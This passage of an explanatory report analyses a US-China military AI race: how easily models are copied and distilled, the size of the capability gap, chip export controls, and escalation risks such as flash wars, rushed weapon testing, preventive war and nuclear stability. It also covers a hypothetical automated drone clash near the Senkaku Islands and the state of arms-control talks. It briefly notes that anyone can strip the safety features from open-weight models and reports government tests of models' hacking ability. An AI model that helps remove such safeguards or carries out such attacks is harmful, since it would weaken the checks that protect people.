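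Small errors in military software can be just as serious. Gilli and Gilli wrote in War on the Rocks that even a fairly low rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code causes problems that are slow to fix. A modern fighter runs on millions of lines, and at that rate each million would contain 5,900 defects. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. A country that can't copy a weapon may be able to buy it, as Indonesia bought Chinese and Turkish drones.

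Gilli and Gilli were wrong about drones, or at least cheap ones. In 2019 they said that the debate about drone warfare had almost faded away, because drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures and needed communications that most countries lacked. Ukraine and Russia have since used small drones in enormous numbers. Many of them are assembled from commercial parts, and neither army needed to master fighter engines to build them. Jamming does stop many drones, so the weakness Gilli and Gilli identified was real, but the drones cost only a few hundred or a few thousand dollars each, and an army can afford to lose them.

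AI models are even easier to copy than drones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download it, run it and remove its safety features. A follower can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another. Horowitz points out that creating an advanced algorithm takes far more computing hardware than running the finished one. A follower can therefore skip the step that needs the most hardware.

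How long a lead lasts depends on which part of military AI a country leads in. Other countries may match a better language model within months. Copying an uncrewed jet that flies with fighters could take many years, because it combines software with an airframe, an engine, sensors and secure radio links. A sonar program is somewhere in between, because the methods may be public but the recordings that make it work are secret.

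### How far ahead the United States is

By most measures, Chinese models are several months behind the American leaders. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the leading models.

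The gap looks smaller when measured in test scores. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index puts it at 2.7 per cent. This is consistent with a gap of several months, because once the best models answer nearly every question on a test, months of progress may add only a few points.

The best open-weight models are Chinese. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations judged that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, was probably the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model in the world. When Moonshot publishes its weights, the PLA gets a good model without having to develop one, but so do the armed forces of Taiwan, Japan and India, if they are willing to trust it.

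Hacking tests show how quickly a gap can change. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest American models. It scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Less than five months later, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated company networks, at a cost of about $42 per successful attack (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). China had not necessarily drawn level, because the two results come from different tests and Anthropic had already released a successor, Mythos 5.2, in November. But anyone could now download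 a model with hacking abilities similar to those of a restricted American one.

Other observers expect the gap to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Nine months would still be well within the range Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. None of these comparisons includes unreleased models from either country or measures military performance.

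### When AI speeds up AI research

The strongest argument for a lasting lead is that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. American laboratories already use their own models for a growing share of their research. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable work that people do on computers. That work includes a lot of AI research.

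Suppose the leading American laboratories are seven months ahead of Chinese ones when their models double the speed of research. If the Chinese laboratories reach the same point seven months later and their research also doubles in speed, the gap grows to 14 months of work at the old pace and then stops growing. China would still be seven months behind on the calendar, but each month would produce twice as much research as before. If the Chinese laboratories never speed up, the gap reaches 19 months of work at the old pace after a year and keeps growing by another month of work every month.

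Whether the leader extends its lead depends on what the follower can do once it has a similar model. Running thousands of AI researchers at once takes many chips, so a country could have such a model and still be unable to use it at full scale. But leaks, open publication and distillation would help the follower get a similar model sooner.

A growing lead in AI models would increase some kinds of military power much faster than others. In cyber operations, a better model could find and exploit flaws in an enemy's software within days, though the advantage may not last because defenders can use similar models to find and fix the same flaws. In weapons design, AI can suggest thousands of shapes for a missile or an antenna, but engineers still have to build and test the promising ones, and factories have to produce them. The need for the tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli describe would slow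 this work unless AI could replace that knowledge, which is possible but has not yet happened for fighter engines.

Countries that fall behind can therefore usually catch up in the AI that armed forces use now. They might not be able to catch up in the most advanced models if research speeds up a lot and they lack the chips to keep pace.

### Chips and export controls

Chips are the main means the United States has of slowing China down. They can be counted and inspected, at least in principle, which is much harder with ideas or software. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips to China's 4.6 million in 2025, and the American chips were better on average. But CSIS argued that these totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one laboratory to match the best American models, and it thought China probably could.

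Armed forces need chips to run AI as well as to train it. According to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, one of Project Maven's first problems was that the Pentagon's existing computers were completely unsuited to modern AI.

Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* reports that President Trump reversed course in late 2025 and let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, again seek licences to sell its H200 chip to China. Some Republicans in Congress want a law giving Congress control over such exports.

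The PLA's tenders show that it can benefit from American chips either by buying them or by using a supplier's computers that contain them. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which U.S. export controls cover, for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Another unit wanted ten million hours of supercomputer time and required the supplier to have certain Nvidia chips, so the unit would not have needed to buy its own.

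The PLA also benefits from American-designed chips indirectly, by adopting commercial models that Chinese companies trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for DeepSeek models to translate documents, analyse flight paths, control groups of uncrewed vehicles and help with "psychological attack". One unit wanted a training ground for hackers that would work with DeepSeek. These requests only show what the PLA wants, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't tell how widely it uses American chips. Many other tenders require Chinese technology.

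Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. After reports of the PLA's requests, a company spokesman pointed out that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than the documents mention. That is a good reply to the worry that the PLA will train its own leading model, but a weak one if the PLA wants to run a model that DeepSeek has already trained. Sixteen H100s are plenty to run the model that the PLA laboratory named.

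Smugglers and middlemen also get around the controls. WireScreen's *Red line* describes a network of PLA units, shell companies, state-owned firms and commercial intermediaries that kept buying restricted chips after each new set of rules. Nvidia's A100, which Washington banned in October 2022, appears in 177 procurement records. Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). But WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages, so the controls have slowed the PLA's purchases and made them more expensive.

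On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers setting up restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology that developers have already made public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect. The draft would not restrict most of China's AI exports, but it suggests that Beijing believes it has technology worth keeping from others.

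### Do controls slow the race or spur it?

Supporters of controls argue that if the PLA depends on commercial models, and commercial laboratories depend on American chips, then fewer chips mean weaker military AI. Probasco and colleagues likewise expect looser controls to help the PLA. Critics doubt that the controls can work for long. James Lewis of CEPA argues that there is no chokepoint for AI, because a country can combine many weaker chips or improve its software. An earlier study, CSET's *Silicon Twist*, warned that limits on chips could be counterproductive. Ding thinks Washington should put more effort into spreading AI through its own economy than into keeping innovations from China.

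Slowing China's technology also would not necessarily slow an arms race. In the Richardson example, two identical rivals each settled at a budget of 100. If controls only raised China's burden of cost from 0.4 to 0.45, Chinese spending would settle at about 78 and American spending at about 83. But if the controls also raised China's grievance from 10 to 15, both budgets would stay at 100.

Export controls on chips have probably slowed Chinese AI by some months while increasing China's determination to compete. PLA units have had trouble buying chips, which is consistent with the controls making it harder for China to compete. But Beijing has also told Chinese laboratories to use fewer foreign chips, and the company Zhipu reportedly trains models on chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. That may be a good trade for Washington if the next few months of AI progress are unusually important,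 but a poor one if the competition lasts for decades.

### What each lead would be worth in a war over Taiwan

The American lead in general AI models would probably matter little in the first weeks of a war. Better models would help staff translate intercepted messages and revise plans, but the PLA would have models nearly as good. A lead in specialised military software could matter much more. If new Chinese sonar software could reliably find American submarines, the United States might have to keep some of them farther from the landing area. That advantage could last for years, because neither navy publishes its sonar recordings or algorithms.

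The American lead in chips would also matter little at first, because both sides would fight with the computers and trained models they already had. In a long war, the side with more chips could retrain its software faster as the enemy changed tactics. But a war over Taiwan could stop the island's chip factories and destroy much of the American lead, because the United States depends on those factories more than China does. This is partly because American export controls have already forced China to look elsewhere.

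China's advantage in mass production would matter more, especially if the war lasted months. Chinese factories could replace lost drones and missiles close to the battlefield, while American supplies would have to cross the Pacific. But the advantage is smaller for the cheapest drones, because they cannot fly across the Taiwan Strait. China would need larger and more expensive ones until its troops were ashore, while Taiwan could use short-range drones from the first day if it had bought enough beforehand.

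The American lead in combat experience would matter most at the start of a war. But American crews have fought mainly weaker enemies, so they too would face surprises when a major power jammed their signals and attacked their satellites. The PLA could learn quickly during the war, but an invasion fleet is hard to replace. If the PLA needed three weeks to discover which of its targeting programs failed under jamming, it might by then have lost the ships it needed to try again.

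## How a race for the lead could change crises and arms control

Even if no country can keep a lead in most military AI for long, trying to gain one could make war more likely or harder to stop. It could speed up decisions, cut weapons testing short, lead governments to expect few losses from a clash, tempt a government to attack before it falls behind, or make nuclear deterrence less stable. None of these dangers requires an arms race that meets all four conditions, and most could arise simply because a government believes a rival is pulling ahead.

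### Decisions at machine speed

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares was at one point down about 9 per cent for the day. Much of the fall came within minutes, and prices had largely recovered half an hour later. Trading programs made the fall worse by reacting to one another. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders' programs bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts, largely among themselves, and ended up holding only about 200 more. An automatic five-second halt on a Chicago exchange helped end the slide.

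Scharre fears a "flash war", in which two countries' military systems react to each other the way trading algorithms do in a stock market flash crash. Stock exchanges now stop trading when prices move too fast, but he points out that no outside authority can pause a war.

Officers could lose the ability to intervene in time during a fight, even if neither side wants this. One navy might let its ships' defences fire automatically because its crews can't react quickly enough to a large missile salvo. Its rival would then have to find and strike targets faster to have any effect, so it might remove an approval step from its own procedures. After several such changes, officers on both sides would still have the authority to intervene, but they would learn what had happened only after the next exchange had begun.

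American destroyers have been able to fire defensive missiles automatically for decades, and RAND's war game around Japan suggested that such speed can cause unplanned escalation. But there is no known case of a real crisis escalating because two countries' AI systems reacted to each other, so much of the argument rests on a loose comparison with automated trading. Trading programs can complete thousands of sales in a second, while weapons take time to reach their targets. A propeller-driven drone flying at 250 kilometres an hour needs 24 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, so there would be time to make a telephone call before it arrived.

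Before 2030, a runaway exchange is most plausible in cyber operations and in air and missile defence, where people already have only seconds or minutes to decide. A whole campaign that moves too fast for generals to follow is much less likely by then, although the Pentagon's plan to use AI agents in carrying out strikes is a step towards one.

### Weapons that enter service too early

Finance also provides an example of how a deadline can undermine testing. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software to join a New York Stock Exchange programme when it opened on 1 August. A technician failed to install it on one of the firm's eight servers. Old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

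A defence ministry in a race may shorten its own trials to keep up with a rival, for example if it thinks the PLA will field a drone swarm next year. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is riskier with AI than with older weapons. AI systems are often brittle, meaning that they can fail suddenly in conditions that differ from their training data, even when the differences would seem irrelevant to a person. A weapon tested only in a mild European climate might do badly in East Asia. Engineers can make this worse by repeatedly adjusting the software until it passes trials in one place.

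That example is uncomfortable for Japan and Taiwan, which draw many of their lessons about drones from Ukraine. Software that recognises a tank in a Ukrainian field may not recognise a landing craft in heavy rain off Taiwan, and its makers may not find out until a war begins.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also suggest that governments unsure of what their AI can do might seek out conflicts to test it in. This is speculative, though armies do learn from wars they enter for other reasons.

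Long service doesn't guarantee safety either. The American Patriot air-defence system had been in service for almost twenty years when its batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. These incidents are good evidence that automated weapons can fail in ways their users don't expect, but they don't show how racing affects risk. The evidence for that comes from the race experiment, in which rivalry led people to take more risks, and from Hegseth's statement that moving too slowly is worse than imperfect alignment.

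Armed forces also have their own reasons to test weapons, since a faulty swarm could attack their own ships. Chinese military authors have complained about poor testing without prompting from abroad. Some failures may only lose a battle for the side using the weapon. The danger to other countries is greatest when the weapon is on patrol in peacetime, because a mistake then could start a conflict. Untested software could reach patrols well before 2030, given how quickly the Pentagon wants to adopt new commercial models.

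### Clashes that seem cheap

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons could cause more wars even if they work perfectly. Leaders hesitate to start a conflict partly because their own soldiers will die and voters will blame them. If machines replace the soldiers, leaders risk less blame. Invading a much weaker country becomes easier to justify at home, and leaders of equally matched countries may allow more small clashes, any of which could escalate. The effect gets stronger as the weapons improve.

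The opposite argument is that a government can forgive the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He would have found it much harder to hold back if an American pilot had died.

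Both arguments can be right, because drones may make incidents more frequent and each incident less dangerous. If two rivals have ten incidents a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to serious fighting, the chance of serious fighting in a given year is about 18 per cent. If drones halve the risk per incident but triple the number of incidents, the yearly chance rises to about 26 per cent. With the same halved risk but only 50 per cent more incidents, it falls to about 14 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures for the East China Sea, but the example shows why one forgiven shootdown is not enough to tell whether drones make serious fighting more or less likely.

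Chinese drones often fly near Japan. Japan's Joint Staff reported Chinese or presumed Chinese drones off the country's south-west on 5, 11, 12, 19, 25 and 27 November 2026. It also reported that on 3 December a TB-001, a drone that can carry weapons, passed between Taiwan and Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island, flew on to waters off Ishigaki and turned back. Japan sent up crewed fighters every time. The notices do not mention any violation of Japanese airspace. China also sends crewed aircraft, so these flights don't prove that drones have increased the total number of flights.

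China risks only a machine on these drone flights, while Japan risks the pilots it sends to meet them and uses up their flying hours. Japan could correct this imbalance by sending drones instead, which would put fewer people in danger but also give China one less reason to be careful. Of the five mechanisms, risking machines instead of people needs the least new technology, and it could become more important each year as Japan and Taiwan take delivery of their own drones.

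### Attacking before it is too late

A state that expects to fall behind might prefer to fight now. Political scientists usually analyse this incentive with bargaining theory, which holds that because war is destructive, two states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon showed in 1995 that they may still fail if power is shifting, because the rising state cannot make a binding promise not to demand more once it is stronger.

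Suppose a declining state and its rival dispute an island worth 50 points in each of two periods, and a war in the first period would decide who holds it in both. The declining state has an 80 per cent chance of winning now and would lose 5 points by fighting, so attacking is worth 75 points. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 30 per cent. Its rival can let it have the whole island in the first period, worth 50 points, but in the second will concede only the 10 points the declining state could then expect from fighting (30 per cent of 50, minus 5). Waiting is worth at most 60 points, so the declining state attacks.

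A promise of 30 points in the second period would have left both states better off than the war, but the rising state would have no reason to keep it.

The result depends on these numbers. If the chance of winning fell only from 80 to 70 per cent, waiting would be worth 80 points and the two states could settle. If losses from war were 60 points instead of 5, as they might be against a nuclear power, attacking would be worth only 20. Preventive war is therefore a danger when the expected shift in power is large and fast, the rising state cannot make a credible promise, an attack now would stop the shift, and the losses from war look small enough to make attacking worthwhile.

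Military AI meets the second of these conditions, because nobody can check whether a country is keeping a promise not to improve its software. It fits the others poorly. Followers can usually catch up with new models within months, so falling behind is not comparable to a fall from 80 to 30. An attacker can bomb a data centre or a chip factory, but copies of a program may survive elsewhere. And a war between China and the United States would be enormously expensive.

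Past cases suggest caution too. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first nuclear test in 1964, but President Johnson decided against it. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Two developments could make the danger of preventive war more serious. If AI began to speed up its own improvement and one country lacked the chips to follow, that country's leaders might expect a large and permanent loss of power. Taiwan could also become harder to invade as it buys drones, which might persuade Beijing to act soon or not at all. China would have this motive even if the drones contained no AI. A preventive war over AI itself is probably the worst of the five dangers, but it is still the least likely before 2030.

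### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers have strategic stability when none of them sees a gain in striking first or fears losing its ability to retaliate. Most of them protect that ability by hiding some missiles in submarines or on trucks. AI could help an enemy find these missiles by combining satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and sonar. Their owner might respond by spreading out its missiles early in a crisis, building more warheads or preparing to launch as soon as it detected an attack. Each step makes an accidental or mistaken launch more likely.

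Military AI built for conventional war can still make a rival worry about the safety of its nuclear forces. The PLA's sonar software may be meant for finding American attack submarines, but it might also find the ones that carry nuclear missiles. American efforts to track Chinese submarines create the same worry in Beijing.

Destroying a hidden force is much harder than finding part of it. If a country had 60 mobile launchers and an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, the attacker would have less than a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, the chance would be about 55 per cent. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft made roughly 1,500 strikes on targets connected with Iraq's Scud missiles without a confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. Both sensors and decoys have improved a great deal since then.

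Leaders can fear this ability long before a rival has it. The Department of War estimated China's stockpile at just over 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons explain that growth better than AI does, but Chinese planners who already worry about a surprise attack would probably assume the worst about what American software can do.

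The same technology could also calm crises. If China could reliably detect an attack and rule out false alarms, its leaders would have less reason to launch in haste. China is building warning satellites and radars, and AI could help sort their data. But a government with good warning may also adopt a policy of launching before enemy missiles land, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. Whether AI helps depends partly on whether it gives officers in his position better evidence or only leaves them less time to decide.

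Submarines in the open ocean will probably still be hard to find in 2030. Mobile missiles on land are more exposed, so Chinese and Russian fears about them may grow first.

### Two drones near the Senkaku Islands

Several of these mechanisms could operate in one small incident. In a hypothetical example set in 2028, a Chinese TB-001 drone flies towards the airspace of the Senkaku Islands with an electronic warfare aircraft behind it. An unarmed Japanese patrol drone follows the TB-001, and a Japanese destroyer is within missile range. *Japan Intercepts Chinese TB-001 'Twin-Tailed Scorpion' Drone Over East China Sea* (Satam, 2026) reported the same pairing of Chinese aircraft off Japan in August 2026. The table compares how the incident might unfold if people approved each step and if both sides had automated their responses.

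| Time | People approve each step | Automated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The Japanese drone releases flares as a warning | The same |
| 5 seconds | The Chinese operator sees the flares and asks a superior what to do | Chinese software classifies the flares as a missile launch, and the second aircraft jams the Japanese drone |
| 20 seconds | Both drones keep flying | Japanese software classifies the loss of contact as an attack, and the destroyer's radar locks on to the TB-001 |
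| 40 seconds | The superior is still asking questions | The TB-001 fires at the Japanese drone |
| 2 minutes | The Chinese operator turns the drone away | The destroyer shoots down the TB-001 |
| 15 minutes | Japan records another approach | Officials in both capitals receive their first reports |
| That evening | The two foreign ministries exchange protests | Each government has a log that begins with a hostile act by the other |

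There is no public evidence that either country's patrol drones respond like this today. But none of the automated rules is absurd by itself, and warning flares are meant for a pilot who knows what they mean. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give a similar example, in which an autonomous border patrol mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back or recommends doing so.

In the automated version, one slow decision at any point could have stopped the exchange. If a Japanese officer had been required to approve the radar lock, for example, the Chinese software would have had nothing to respond to. Automation could even be safer than human judgement if both sides programmed their drones to turn away when a signal was unclear, because a nervous operator might not turn away.

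Nobody has died in either version, and Tokyo and Beijing could still decide that two lost drones are not worth a war. That would be harder if Japan had also sent up a crewed fighter, as it does now. A missile that missed the drone and killed the pilot would change the crisis completely. The United States has said that its defence treaty with Japan covers the islands.

Politics could make even the loss of a drone hard for a government to ignore. In 2013, after Tokyo discussed shooting down Chinese drones, China's defence ministry said it would regard doing so as an act of war. In 2023 Japan relaxed its rules to let its forces fire on uncrewed aircraft that enter its airspace, which they could normally do before only in self-defence. The two defence ministries opened a hotline that year, but an exchange of fire between automated systems would be over before anyone could use it.

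### Why software is hard to inspect

An agreement on how drones may respond would reduce this risk if each side could trust the other to keep it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) explain why rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could save them a lot of money. They argue that the inspections needed to catch cheating may also show a rival how to win a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough about compliance without revealing too much about weaknesses. They found this problem in Iraq after 1991, in the competition between the great powers before the Second World War and in the Cold War.

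Inspectors could sometimes verify nuclear treaties by counting weapons, which taught them little about how to stop those weapons. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year to check the number of missiles and warheads.

For software, the need to verify compliance conflicts almost directly with the need to protect military secrets. Suppose China and Japan agreed that no drone may fire without an operator's approval. A Chinese inspector who only watched a demonstration of a Japanese drone could not rule out a hidden mode that lets it fire without approval. The inspector would need the code, the trained model and probably the test data, and would also learn from them which ships the drone recognises, which it misses and how to jam it. Even a perfect inspection would be out of date after the next software update.

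*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two features of technologies with both civilian and military uses that affect arms control: how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspections have to be more intrusive when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, inspectors end up inside many companies and bases that have nothing to do with the treaty. Agreements are hardest when both problems occur together.

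Battleships were relatively easy to limit because anyone could tell one from a merchant ship and only navies had them. This helped the great powers agree on limits in Washington in 1922. Military AI is much harder to separate from civilian AI. A model that translates letters for a bank can also translate intercepted messages, and the same data centre can serve a hospital and a general staff.

These arguments do not rule out agreements on behaviour that each side can observe with its own radar, such as how close a drone may come to another aircraft or whether armed drones may fly near disputed islands. China and the United States agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014, though mainly for crewed ones. Extending such rules to drones would not slow a race in software, but it would address the Senkaku incident without requiring either side to disclose its code.

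### Where agreements and talks stand

The most important statement on AI and nuclear weapons came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to want otherwise, and the statement includes no way to verify compliance. It also doesn't cover earlier steps, where AI is more likely to be used, such as warning of an attack or recommending a response.

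Wider efforts have gone less well. At a summit on responsible military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration, but the two leading powers, the United States and China, did not. Voluntary principles don't require inspections, so their decision not to endorse the declaration suggests that verification is not the only obstacle to agreement.

The main legal forum is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and works by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that its review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference instead told a group of experts to draft an instrument in 2027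 and 2028, and left open whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 governments in favour, though JURIST describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Under the consensus rule, a single member can block a treaty even if all of them support it. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

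China's position differs from both Washington's and Moscow's. In April 2018 it told the convention's experts that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons very narrowly. Among other things, the weapon had to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond what people expected. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise a definition that requires this kind of learning because it excludes most systems already in use. They would apply stricter oversight to any military system that depends on machine learning, carries its particular risks and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice.

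A ban on use alone can still help. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production. The great powers kept large stocks but mostly did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, partly because they feared retaliation. A similar ban on autonomous weapons might restrain armies in wartime, but governments could still race to build the weapons before a war.

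Talks between the United States and China have moved faster this year. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed to new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. At a second summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

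The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying both sides agree that "no major military operation should be launched without a human ...". This goes beyond the Lima statement because it covers conventional war. But this is Bessent's account, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

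Bessent's wording covers only "major" operations, which would exclude a drone patrol near the Senkaku Islands. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves 50 targets in an hour would count as involved. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warned in 2024 that keeping a human "in the loop" could come to mean having someone press a button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why.

Military hotlines and rules for encounters are less ambitious and probably more useful in the next few years. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported that the two armed forces agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described China's statement on the summit as light on details. Officers from both sides met in Washington on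 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) carried a statement from China's defence ministry that the aim was to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profil, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the memorandum.

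Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A signed memorandum would help American and Chinese officers stop a clash between their forces. It would not bind Japan, whose aircraft meet Chinese drones several times a month, so Tokyo and Beijing would have to agree on their own rules for those encounters.
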